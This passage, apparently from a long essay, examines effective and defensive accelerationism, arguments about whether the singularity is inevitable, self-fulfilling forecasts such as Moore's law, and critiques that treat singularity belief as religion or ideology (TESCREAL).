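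Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He accuses their supporters of a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names that include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. He also lists bureaucracy, central planning, monopolies and universities as enemies. He does not distinguish between opposing a technology and checking whether it works safely, which is what engineers in most industries mean by risk management. He also claims that the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain of it, was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s, especially laws on air pollution.

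Andreessen describes his position as a material philosophy, not a political one, and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. It is hard to disagree with Meyer about the politics, since Andreessen condemns socialism and says that a universal basic income would turn people into farm animals kept by the state. His denial of utopianism is easier to defend, because he says that change happens only at the margin, but a few pages earlier he proposes to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

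In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues object most to e/acc's faith in markets. They write that its supporters want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system and completely neglect social innovation. The last charge is slightly overstated, because the 2022 notes propose new online states that would compete for members and try different forms of government.

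### Defensive accelerationism

Six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin replied with *My techno-optimism* (2023), a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but disagreed that speed is all that matters. He argued that the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce the technologies people most need, so people should choose which ones to accelerate. He called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

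Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He lists air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, early detection and faster vaccines as defences against disease. He wants to counter hackers with software mathematically proven to do what it should, and with cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. He also favours tools such as Community Notes, the system on Twitter that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree find it helpful. Local power and communications would help a region survive an attack on the national grid.

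The same inventions can lead to different results depending on which comes first. Suppose somebody releases an engineered germ that each carrier passes on to three others. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection alone adds about 59,000 new cases. If buildings already have filters and lamps that cut transmission by 70%, each carrier infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. Installing the same equipment a year later saves far fewer people. Private buyers tend to spend too little on it beforehand, since clean air in a station also protects passengers who didn't pay.

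Many technologies, however, serve both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and research on vaccines may require work with dangerous germs. The record of human defence is also less comforting than Buterin suggests. The problems he says people have solved, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer, lasted for years and gave people time to respond, while a superintelligence that escaped control might not give them that time.

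Buterin treats AI as a special case because it could replace humans as the cleverest beings on Earth. He hopes that people will keep up by linking their brains to computers, which is close to the route that Vinge preferred. In January 2025 he added a fallback in "d/acc: one year later". Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies. If danger seemed near, these bodies could together cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two to gain time. The proposal fits oddly with his support for decentralisation, since it would give a handful of organisations power over the whole industry. He tried to limit that power by making permission all or nothing, so that they couldn't turn off one country's chips and leave another's running. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he discussed trust in authority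 as an overlooked source of disagreement about AI, and his own plan shows that such trust is hard to avoid.

Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon wants progress as fast as possible, while Buterin wants more care to avoid a concentration of power and a loss of control. That April, the venture firm a16z reposted the episode as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

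### The movement in 2025 and 2026

Verdon now spends less time on the case for speed than on the danger of one company or government holding all the power. He told Manifold in the summer of 2026 that the greatest danger was a large gap in AI capability, which would let whoever was ahead predict and control everyone else. He accused Anthropic of being obsessed with building a single dominant AI, and cited its recent clash with the Trump administration over its strongest models as proof that concentrated power backfires. His remedy is to spread capable models widely through open source. He said he broadly agreed with the administration's AI policy, and he praised Elon Musk's plans for computing in space as e/acc gospel. He was also working on formal papers with colleagues of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and said he had come to Berkeley, where many of his opponents work, in search of a synthesis.

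His two aims conflict if an intelligence explosion is possible, because the faster AI improves itself, the less likely it is that power will stay evenly spread. Under the equation used earlier for Good's argument, with k at 1.5, a laboratory that starts at 1 reaches 400 by time 1.9, while a rival that starts at 0.9 reaches only 92. The leader's 11% advantage has become more than fourfold, and soon afterwards it grows without limit. Open source would narrow the gap if the leader shared its best models, but a leader in that position has a strong reason to keep them to itself.

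Verdon no longer thinks of the singularity as a wall. He compares it to the horizon of a black hole, which looks like a boundary from outside, although someone falling through a large one would notice nothing special. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from the coordinates used to describe the space, not from the space itself. Longitude, for example, is undefined at the North Pole, though the ice there is ordinary. Verdon thinks people see a singularity because they measure all intelligence by human standards. This is a neat answer to Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the transition, but it isn't reassuring, because anyone who crosses the horizon still can't come back.

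Andreessen has not retracted any of the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued the conversation about it that Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) recorded when it came out. In November 2025, when Pope Leo XIV asked people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment, Andreessen posted a meme mocking him and later deleted it. His politics have become more partisan since he wrote that techno-optimists were not necessarily left wing or right wing. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), drawing on Lê's essay in *Aeon*, counts him among the influential investors who moved to the Republicans because they thought a Democratic government was trying to dictate to Silicon Valley.

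No one knows how many people support e/acc. It has no membership, and the usual evidence of its strength is follower counts, people adding "e/acc" to their names and podcast appearances. The people involved in these podcasts overlap a good deal. Erik Torenberg, who interviewed the two anonymous founders in 2023, now appears on a show produced by Andreessen's firm, and Lonsdale is a technology investor. Verdon says founders in San Francisco lean towards e/acc and people in Berkeley towards caution, which is probably true but is only his impression.

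Opinion polls come closer to measuring public support for the policy of accelerating AI. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The 9% is not a measure of the movement's size, because people can want faster AI development without having heard of effective accelerationism.

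## Why urge on what is said to be inevitable

Effective accelerationists campaign for an outcome they also say nobody can prevent. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes texts in which they describe an engine of technocapitalism that "cannot be stopped" and also set out "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity". If an unstoppable process leads to the singularity, its probability is already 100% and nobody can raise it. But if people can raise the probability, they can presumably also lower it, so something could stop the singularity.

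Marc Andreessen's manifesto has the same difficulty. Fortune (2023) quotes his belief that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward", and the Genetic Literacy Project quotes his wish to "ensure the techno-capital upward spiral continues forever".

### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers argued about a puzzle of this form more than two thousand years ago. Cicero, in *On Fate*, calls it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. A sick man reasons that fate has already settled whether he will recover. If he is going to recover, he will do so whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he isn't, a doctor won't help, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero adds that the argument works just as well without the word "fate", if "you will recover" has been true for all eternity.

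The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate determines everything, answered that some outcomes are fated only together with the acts that lead to them. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, the sick man's recovery and his call to the doctor may belong to one chain of causes. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, points out that the wrestling example could mislead, since nobody can wrestle alone but some patients do recover without a doctor. She takes Chrysippus to be referring to whatever causes are at work in the particular case.

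An accelerationist can borrow this reply and say that the singularity is certain, and so are the investments, campaigns and late nights that will bring it about. This is consistent, but it makes the outcome only as certain as the efforts. If enough people stopped working on AI, the singularity would not come, just as Milo would not wrestle without an opponent. Anyone who gives this answer is predicting that people won't stop, and can't also say that stopping would make no difference.

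People may be able to prevent together what none of them could prevent alone. Suppose 100 laboratories are looking for some discovery, and each has a 5% chance of making it in ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. That chance falls by about 0.03 percentage points if one laboratory gives up, and to zero if they all do. A researcher at one of them can truthfully say that the discovery will probably come with or without her, but only because the other 99 are still looking. Vinge's argument from competition is a reason to expect them to carry on.

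Alexander of Aphrodisias, a philosopher who wrote some four centuries after Chrysippus, used the Idle Argument differently. In Hildebrandt's reading, he argued that it is too risky to believe in fate. If people believe in it and it doesn't exist, some of them will fail to do good they could have done. If they reject it and it does exist, they lose nothing, because they will do what fate requires anyway. This is also a reason to be slow to call the singularity inevitable, though a weaker one, because people who wrongly believe they can stop a technology might spend years on a ban that was bound to fail when they could have been making the technology safer.

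### What is left to change

Urging people on makes sense only if something is still undecided, such as the date. In the example above, halving the number of laboratories lowers the chance of success within ten years only to 92%, but it doubles the average wait from about two years to about four. Someone who thinks superintelligence is certain and will save lives therefore has a reason to hurry it. If superintelligence is certain but could go well or badly, it is sensible to steer its development, which may mean going slower. If it is likely only because people are working for it, then it is not inevitable, and campaigning matters most.

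The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar distinction in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* on Noahpinion. His "active" optimists think that technology will keep advancing, or keep improving people's lives, only if people do the right things. He says these are separate questions, and someone could believe that progress is inevitable but that its benefits depend on good policy.

Vinge thought that the singularity was certain if it was possible at all, but that its character was not yet settled. He recommended research that would "advance us toward the Singularity" by enhancing humans because he hoped to bring about that version of it instead of a worse one.

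Kurzweil's position is harder to classify. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claims that his law of accelerating returns makes the singularity inevitable. In his reply to Bill Joy, he also called nanotechnology inevitable, but ended by saying that "the story of the 21st century has not yet been written" and that people must work hard to make technology serve human values. That leaves open what the singularity will be like. The title of his 2023 essay, "Don't delay AI development for large language models", suggests that he thinks its date is open too. But he has often said that computing power kept growing along the same curve through the Depression and both world wars. If those events didn't change the date, a six-month pause is unlikely to.

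Land thinks that democracy and other brakes can slow capital but never redirect it, so only the date of the outcome is uncertain. His readers can bring that date forward by removing the brakes, but he offers them no benefit from doing so. Despite what he says about the endless spiral, Andreessen belongs with those who think that progress depends on effort, because he names his enemies at length and wouldn't need to fight them if they couldn't win.

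### Unconditional accelerationists and Marxists

In 2016 and 2017 a few bloggers influenced by Land, among them Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger, argued for unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc. They held that no political programme of the left or the right can direct the process, so accelerationism calls for no political action, a conclusion that most accelerationists avoid. Garton called this "antipraxis". In his view people could still do as they liked, as long as they didn't imagine that they were directing history.

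This view is more consistent than e/acc because it doesn't call for any action. But even if nobody is in charge, it doesn't follow that nobody can change the result. No driver controls a traffic jam, yet there would be no jam if enough drivers took the train. The view also gives no reason to oppose regulation. If human plans can't alter the process, regulators can't harm it, and their rules are as much a part of it as the chips are.

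Marxists had the same quarrel in the 1890s. They held that capitalism was bound to collapse, yet they organised parties to bring it down. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. In 1898 the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave essentially the same answer as Chrysippus. He argued that human actions don't help cause an eclipse, but a revolution consists of human actions, so people's efforts are among the causes that make it certain.

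Marx left the date and manner open. He wrote in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't leap over the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, came closer to the unconditional view. He wrote in 1893 that his party was revolutionary but did not make revolutions, because it could no more create one than its opponents could prevent it.

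Events gave little support to the belief that revolution was certain. It came in 1917 in Russia, a mostly peasant country where few Marxists had expected it to come first, and it came largely because Lenin's party organised to seize power. In industrial Germany, where Kautsky's party had been the largest in parliament, capitalism survived. The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci later argued that people who keep losing can draw strength from the thought that history is on their side, but that this belief becomes a danger once they have to lead, because it encourages them to wait.

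Some writers on the accelerationist left still call the future they want inevitable while also denying that it is. Gordon (2021) notes in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic* that Aaron Bastani's book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* describes its future as "inevitable and near at hand" and, within two pages, as a politics "rather than some inevitable future".

### Predictions that make themselves true

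In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails in 1932 because its depositors hear that it is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the rush to withdraw ruins it. Merton added that the prophet will then point to the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

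A self-fulfilling belief has to start out false. If the bank had been insolvent anyway, the rumour would only have anticipated its failure. So when Fisher and Severini call belief in AGI self-fulfilling, they need to show not only that believers invest in it but also that people wouldn't have built it otherwise. Investment may not be enough either, because a machine has to work, whereas a bank's survival depends largely on what its depositors think. In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain started expensive programmes of their own for fear of falling behind. Despite the belief, money and rivalry behind them, these programmes did not produce intelligent computers.

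The claim that nobody can stop AI is more likely to be self-fulfilling than the forecast of AGI itself. If most people believe that resistance is useless, few will resist, and the claim may come true for that reason alone. Campaigners can therefore gain by calling an outcome inevitable while working hard to bring it about, and they may also sincerely believe that it is inevitable.

Hyperstition, the Ccru's word for fictions that make themselves real, is broader than Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, although Land has described it as an experimental science of such prophecies. Merton's depositors have to believe the rumour, but a hyperstition can be a novel that nobody takes as fact. William Gibson's stories of the early 1980s, for example, gave engineers the word "cyberspace" and a picture of something they might like to build. Merton also saw self-fulfilling prophecies as a social problem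 that people could end by giving up the false belief, while the Ccru wanted to create hyperstitions. Land sometimes adds that the future event causes the fiction, a claim as hard to test as his idea that capitalism is an invasion from the future.

Even where a story clearly influenced someone, it may not have changed the outcome much. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. The novel probably helped him see what such a reaction would mean, but German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938 independently of it.

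Language models may turn fiction into fact more directly, since they learn from what people have written, including about AI. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) examined two long exchanges with Claude 3 Opus about consciousness, hyperstition and the end of the world. They traced the model's imagery to sacred texts, science fiction and posts from little-known online communities. This shows where the stories came from, but it is weak evidence that a model would act on them, because Shanahan had used elaborate prompts to get it to play a part.

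### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-known technological forecast to have helped fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. From the early 1990s American chip companies turned the trend into a timetable, and by the end of the decade European and Asian companies had joined them. Their published roadmaps set out how small the parts of a chip should be in each generation over the next fifteen years, and what every kind of equipment would have to do by then. The companies marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

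A timetable helps because no company can shrink chips alone. A finer pattern is useless until one supplier has a machine that can print it, another has chemicals sensitive enough to record it, and others can make the masks and test the results. A supplier that is ready three years early has spent its money too soon, and one that is late loses its customers. So each does best by being ready when it expects the others to be, and the roadmap gave them all the same date. Moore came to call his law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

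In 2001 Kurzweil rejected the view of Randy Isaac of IBM that Moore's law was "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil's chart shows exponential growth from before there were chips, but the industry's goals could still explain the later pace of that growth.

The roadmaps also show that agreeing on a target sped up progress only where the engineering allowed it. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at 11.5 billion cycles a second in 2010 and almost 29 billion in 2016. The same companies had agreed on this figure and wanted to reach it as much as any other. But faster chips overheated, and in 2016 most still ran at 4 billion cycles a second or less, even though the number of transistors on a chip had kept growing throughout.

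This history gives accelerationists only limited support on the singularity. Chip companies aimed at measurable goals a few years away, and customers paid for each step. AI companies can plan data centres in the same way, but nobody can write a specification for superintelligence and divide it among suppliers. The history also weakens the claim that progress is inevitable, because a trend that needs a timetable, thousands of engineers and a growing budget would stop without them.

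Kevin Kelly raises a similar question about space travel in The Technium. In the 1950s, extending a curve of rising speeds gave roughly the right dates for satellites and a Moon landing. People reached the Moon nearly a third of a century sooner than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke had expected. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed a trend with deep roots in technology. Later events make both answers doubtful. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 returned to Earth at almost 40,000 kilometres an hour, and nobody has travelled appreciably faster since. The American government had paid for the Moon landings to beat the Soviet Union, and it cut the funding once it had won.

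### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody could forecast the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge.

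A forecast of a trend seems to avoid this problem. Someone can predict that computing will be cheaper in ten years without knowing how, just as an insurer can predict how many customers will die without knowing which. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although nobody can follow its molecules. The comparison works fairly well for the price of computing, which falls through thousands of small improvements, but badly for an event that depends on one or two discoveries, such as how to put tiny robots in the brain. One or two discoveries are too few to average out.

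Popper also objected that a law of nature holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He wrote that a trend such as population growth might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve in *Science*, fitted to two thousand years of population figures, that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Within about ten years, the world's population growth rate had begun to fall, and it is now less than half its peak.

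Popper's argument applies equally to anyone who is sure that there will never be a singularity, since that is also a claim about what people will discover. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*, was annoyed, and had his idea about the chain reaction soon afterwards.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

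A prediction can also frighten people into preventing what it foretells. Szilard foresaw the bomb and tried to keep the physics secret. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had tested a less pure sample and got a discouraging result, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard's efforts probably helped to slow Germany's work, though they did not stop the bomb from being built.

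A warning that helps prevent a disaster is hard to tell from a false alarm. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But countries that had spent much less also had few failures, so people still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster.

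A forecast of the singularity could help bring it about or help prevent it, depending on whether people see it as a promise or a threat. Vinge expected the idea to become common as the singularity approached, but he denied that fear would stop anyone from developing the technology. Governments could prove him wrong about that by agreeing to stop, even before anyone knows whether he was right that machines will surpass human intelligence.

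## The charges that singularity belief is a religion or an ideology

Many critics of singularity forecasts focus more on the people who believe the forecasts than on the machines. Some argue that these people have lost their belief in God and now look to computers to provide a heaven. Others call the singularity an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that serves those who already have wealth and power. The two charges need different evidence, since a belief can promise eternal life without making anyone rich, and vice versa.

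### Heaven by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers feel out of place in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to enter it in purified bodies.

His main modern examples are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel in more detail. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and will give the saved the bodies of angels. For Moravec and Kurzweil, evolution will soon overcome the limits of the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect people to copy their minds into machines, live on as software and bring back the dead by simulating them. In their account,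 technological progress guarantees the happy ending, as God's plan does in the ancient texts.

Geraci also quotes the believers themselves. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he denied that he had been looking for a substitute for faith and said that being a singularitarian was a matter of understanding.

The parallel fits Kurzweil much better than it fits other writers on the singularity. Good's 1965 argument doesn't involve immortality or resurrection, Vinge wasn't sure that people would survive, and Land offers them nothing. But a loose enough definition of millennialism would include them all. An essay from the Social Science Research Council quotes the historian Frederick Baumgartner, who defines it as the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. By that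 definition, someone who foresaw the effects of steam power in 1780 would have been a millennialist, even though the prediction was correct. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson promised deliverance from an ancient plague when he wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

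Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion affects what people expect of machines. In Shinto, made objects can hold sacred power, as trees and rocks can. Shinto priests performed rituals for some of the first factory robots, and in 1928 some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture. In this tradition, robots become part of the existing sacred world rather than a way for people to leave it. Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of religion, but it does suggest that engineering alone doesn't lead people to want to upload their minds.

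The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn has believed in both Christianity and the singularity. She studied at an evangelical Bible college, lost her faith and a few years later became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In "Ghost in the Cloud" (2017) and her book *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she argues that transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, grew partly out of Christian thought. She found the word "transhuman" in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes how Dante changes as he rises towards heaven. She also cites Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to resurrect the dead, and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected human minds to converge on God.

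O'Gieblyn's experience shows that Kurzweil's ideas can replace a lost religion for at least one reader. Her history shows that Christians had some of these ideas first. That history is weaker evidence about today's believers, few of whom have read Fedorov, and researchers can use a word that comes from Dante without accepting its theology.

### Seven movements and eugenics

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of the second charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

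- transhumanism
- Extropianism, its libertarian branch
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which wants posthuman minds to spread through the universe and remake it
- Rationalism, the community around the LessWrong forum that tries to improve human reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper argues that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenics was the project of improving humanity by controlling who had children. Francis Galton named it in 1883, and in the twentieth century American states sterilised tens of thousands of people against their will.

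Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises the evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In the 1990s, leading figures on the Extropians' email list ranked races by intelligence, and members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. Nick Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had sent to the list in 1996. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from people with an IQ of 100. The movements also share members and donors. Bostrom, for instance, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later made the calculations that longtermists rely on.

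Gebru and Torres infer from these facts that the race to build AGI belongs to a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancement for themselves or their children. But coercion was the worst thing about the first wave, and most transhumanists reject it. The historical link is also much stronger for some of the movements than for others. Transhumanists want to improve the species, but effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty, as Globaia acknowledges, and Good and Vinge came to the singularity by thinking about machines.

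The charge is stronger as a criticism of how these movements think about intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that they rely on the eugenicists' conception of IQ, and that the humanity they promise to liberate does not include Black and other marginalised people. Treating intelligence as a single quantity is a weakness of Good's argument, but people can see that without knowing about Galton's eugenics.

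Huxley is also part of the religious history, because he was a friend of Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. He therefore connects transhumanism with both a Jesuit and the Eugenics Society, and critics can cite either link against it.

### Opponents in one bundle

The acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to ban advanced AI, and Andreessen thinks that slowing it down costs lives. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that they share several assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Brennan thinks the mistake is to assume that anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts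 the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists.

Torres sees a single vision of the future as central to the bundle: abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars, with superintelligent AGI as the most direct way to get there. The writer R. U. Sirius quotes this description in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Andreessen seemed happy with the label, perhaps as a joke. Truthdig reports that he called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while.

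Shared assumptions help explain why both camps care so much about AI, but they don't predict whether someone who holds them will want it banned or subsidized. *Whose Safety?* tries to link the assumptions to behavior by arguing that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the TESCREAL bundle to build AGI first. That may describe some founders of AI companies, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a worldwide ban. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), another critical study, finds that longtermism can either motivate criticism of AI or make AGI look like a necessity.

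Brennan goes too far in saying that the real dispute is only about facts. In this view, people worry about AI if they think it could cause extinction within thirty years, and about climate change if they don't, whatever their philosophy. But people who agree on the facts can still reach very different conclusions because of their philosophy. For example, how long a delay in developing AI is worth accepting for a slightly lower risk of extinction depends almost entirely on whether future people count.

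Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. According to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Engineers know what load a bridge has to carry, but nobody can list everything that people might ask a general system to do. Developers can test for dangers they have thought of, such as help with making weapons, but they learn little about other dangers when a system passes.

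### Prophecy and profit

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that the prophecy of superintelligence is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his account, executives who warn that AI may destroy humanity present themselves as the only people fit to build it. They can then ask for vast investment and light regulation, while the public debates extinction instead of how warehouses monitor their workers.

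O'Sullivan shows that AI companies can benefit from this story, but not that they tell it for that reason. Few industries say publicly that their product could kill everyone, and a company that does so invites regulation. Warnings of catastrophe also don't seem to distract readers from AI's present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, headlines about an AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Such warnings could still distract legislators, who have limited time.

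His argument about dates is stronger. He says that since the middle of the twentieth century forecasters have kept placing human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is soon enough to attract money but too distant for them to be held to account. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Kurzweil is an exception, since his date of 2029 was thirty years away when he gave it and is now three years away.

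Postponing political questions until AGI arrives can also favour those who are building it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the hope that AGI will solve problems such as clean energy. It quotes William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Fin Moorhouse on the "tempting plan" of making superintelligence safe and leaving everything else to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that some problems can't wait, but the plan may still appeal to a politician who doesn't want to raise fuel taxes.

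The most recent and angriest version of the charge is Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), which describes a "cult of AI" whose wealthy members want a world in which other people are superfluous. Maréchal's best evidence is SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June 2026, when much of the company's pitch depended on the claim that the industry was close to AGI or superintelligence. SpaceX is now worth more than $2 trillion, so its owners have an obvious interest in investors believing that claim.

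Maréchal describes the belief in a way that makes it easier to ridicule. She defines AGI and superintelligence as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings, but a machine could match people at most intellectual tasks without being any of these. She also treats the expectation that AI will transform the economy as a product of the cult's ideas, but many people expect this because of what AI already does at work, and don't want to upload their minds.

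### What origins and interests prove

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these ideological roots undermine the intellectual legitimacy of work on AI's long-term dangers. The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) takes the charge of religion further. It says that asking whether Kurzweil's forecast is accurate misunderstands prophecy, and it ends by calling the singularity a remake of old religious fantasies.

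The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but in the 1960s astronomers found the radiation that such a beginning would have left behind. Eugenicists also invented much of modern statistics. Francis Galton developed regression, a way of estimating how one quantity changes with another, to study heredity, and scientists who loathe his politics still use it.

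Motives matter more when a claim rests on someone's word. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and then hears the head of an AI company promise it. If the executive would be 95% likely to make that promise if it were true and 90% likely if it were false, the investor should raise her estimate only to 21%. If she instead heard the same claim from an independent expert, who would be 60% likely to make it if it were true and 15% likely if it were false, she should raise her estimate to 50%. The executive's self-interest is a reason to give his promise little weight, but it isn't evidence against AGI by 2030, so the promise shouldn't lower her estimate below 20%.

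By the same reasoning, people who lose by what they say deserve more attention. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought AGI was near and dangerous, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He may be wrong about AI, but he wasn't warning about it to raise OpenAI's share price.

Sceptics also have intellectual predecessors and interests. When Alan Turing replied to critics of machine intelligence in 1950, the first objection he answered was the theological one that God gives immortal souls only to people. Eden recalls that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that takes money from technology companies, called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for worrying about AI. Brennan comes from the effective altruist and rationalist communities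 criticised under the acronym.

*The Singularity Prophets*, a 2020 essay in Current Affairs, cited the leading AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as experts who considered the danger minimal. LeCun then worked for Facebook, which had reason to want the public calm about AI. He has since founded a start-up that will be worth more if today's chatbots turn out to be a dead end. Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and now warns that AI could cause human extinction. Neither LeCun's interests nor Bengio's change of mind shows which of them is right.

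### Forecasts that people can check

Believers' best reply to the charge that their belief is a religion is that some of their forecasts could turn out to be wrong. Vinge set dates so that people could hold him to them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years, so people will know by 2031 whether he was right.

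Religious movements can also set dates, however, and a date makes a forecast testable only if someone is prepared to say the forecast was wrong. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by 1844, and when nothing happened, some of his followers decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil has sometimes judged his own forecasts almost as leniently. He marked most of his predictions for 2009 correct, while independent graders passed fewer than half.

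People can also doubt the forecasts without calling those who believe them religious or ideological. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci points out that the apocalypses foretold in prophetic books have tended not to happen, and that a machine that answers email is a long way from a godlike one. That record is a good reason to start out sceptical. The remaining distance has to be judged from what machines can do, and they can already do much more than answer email.

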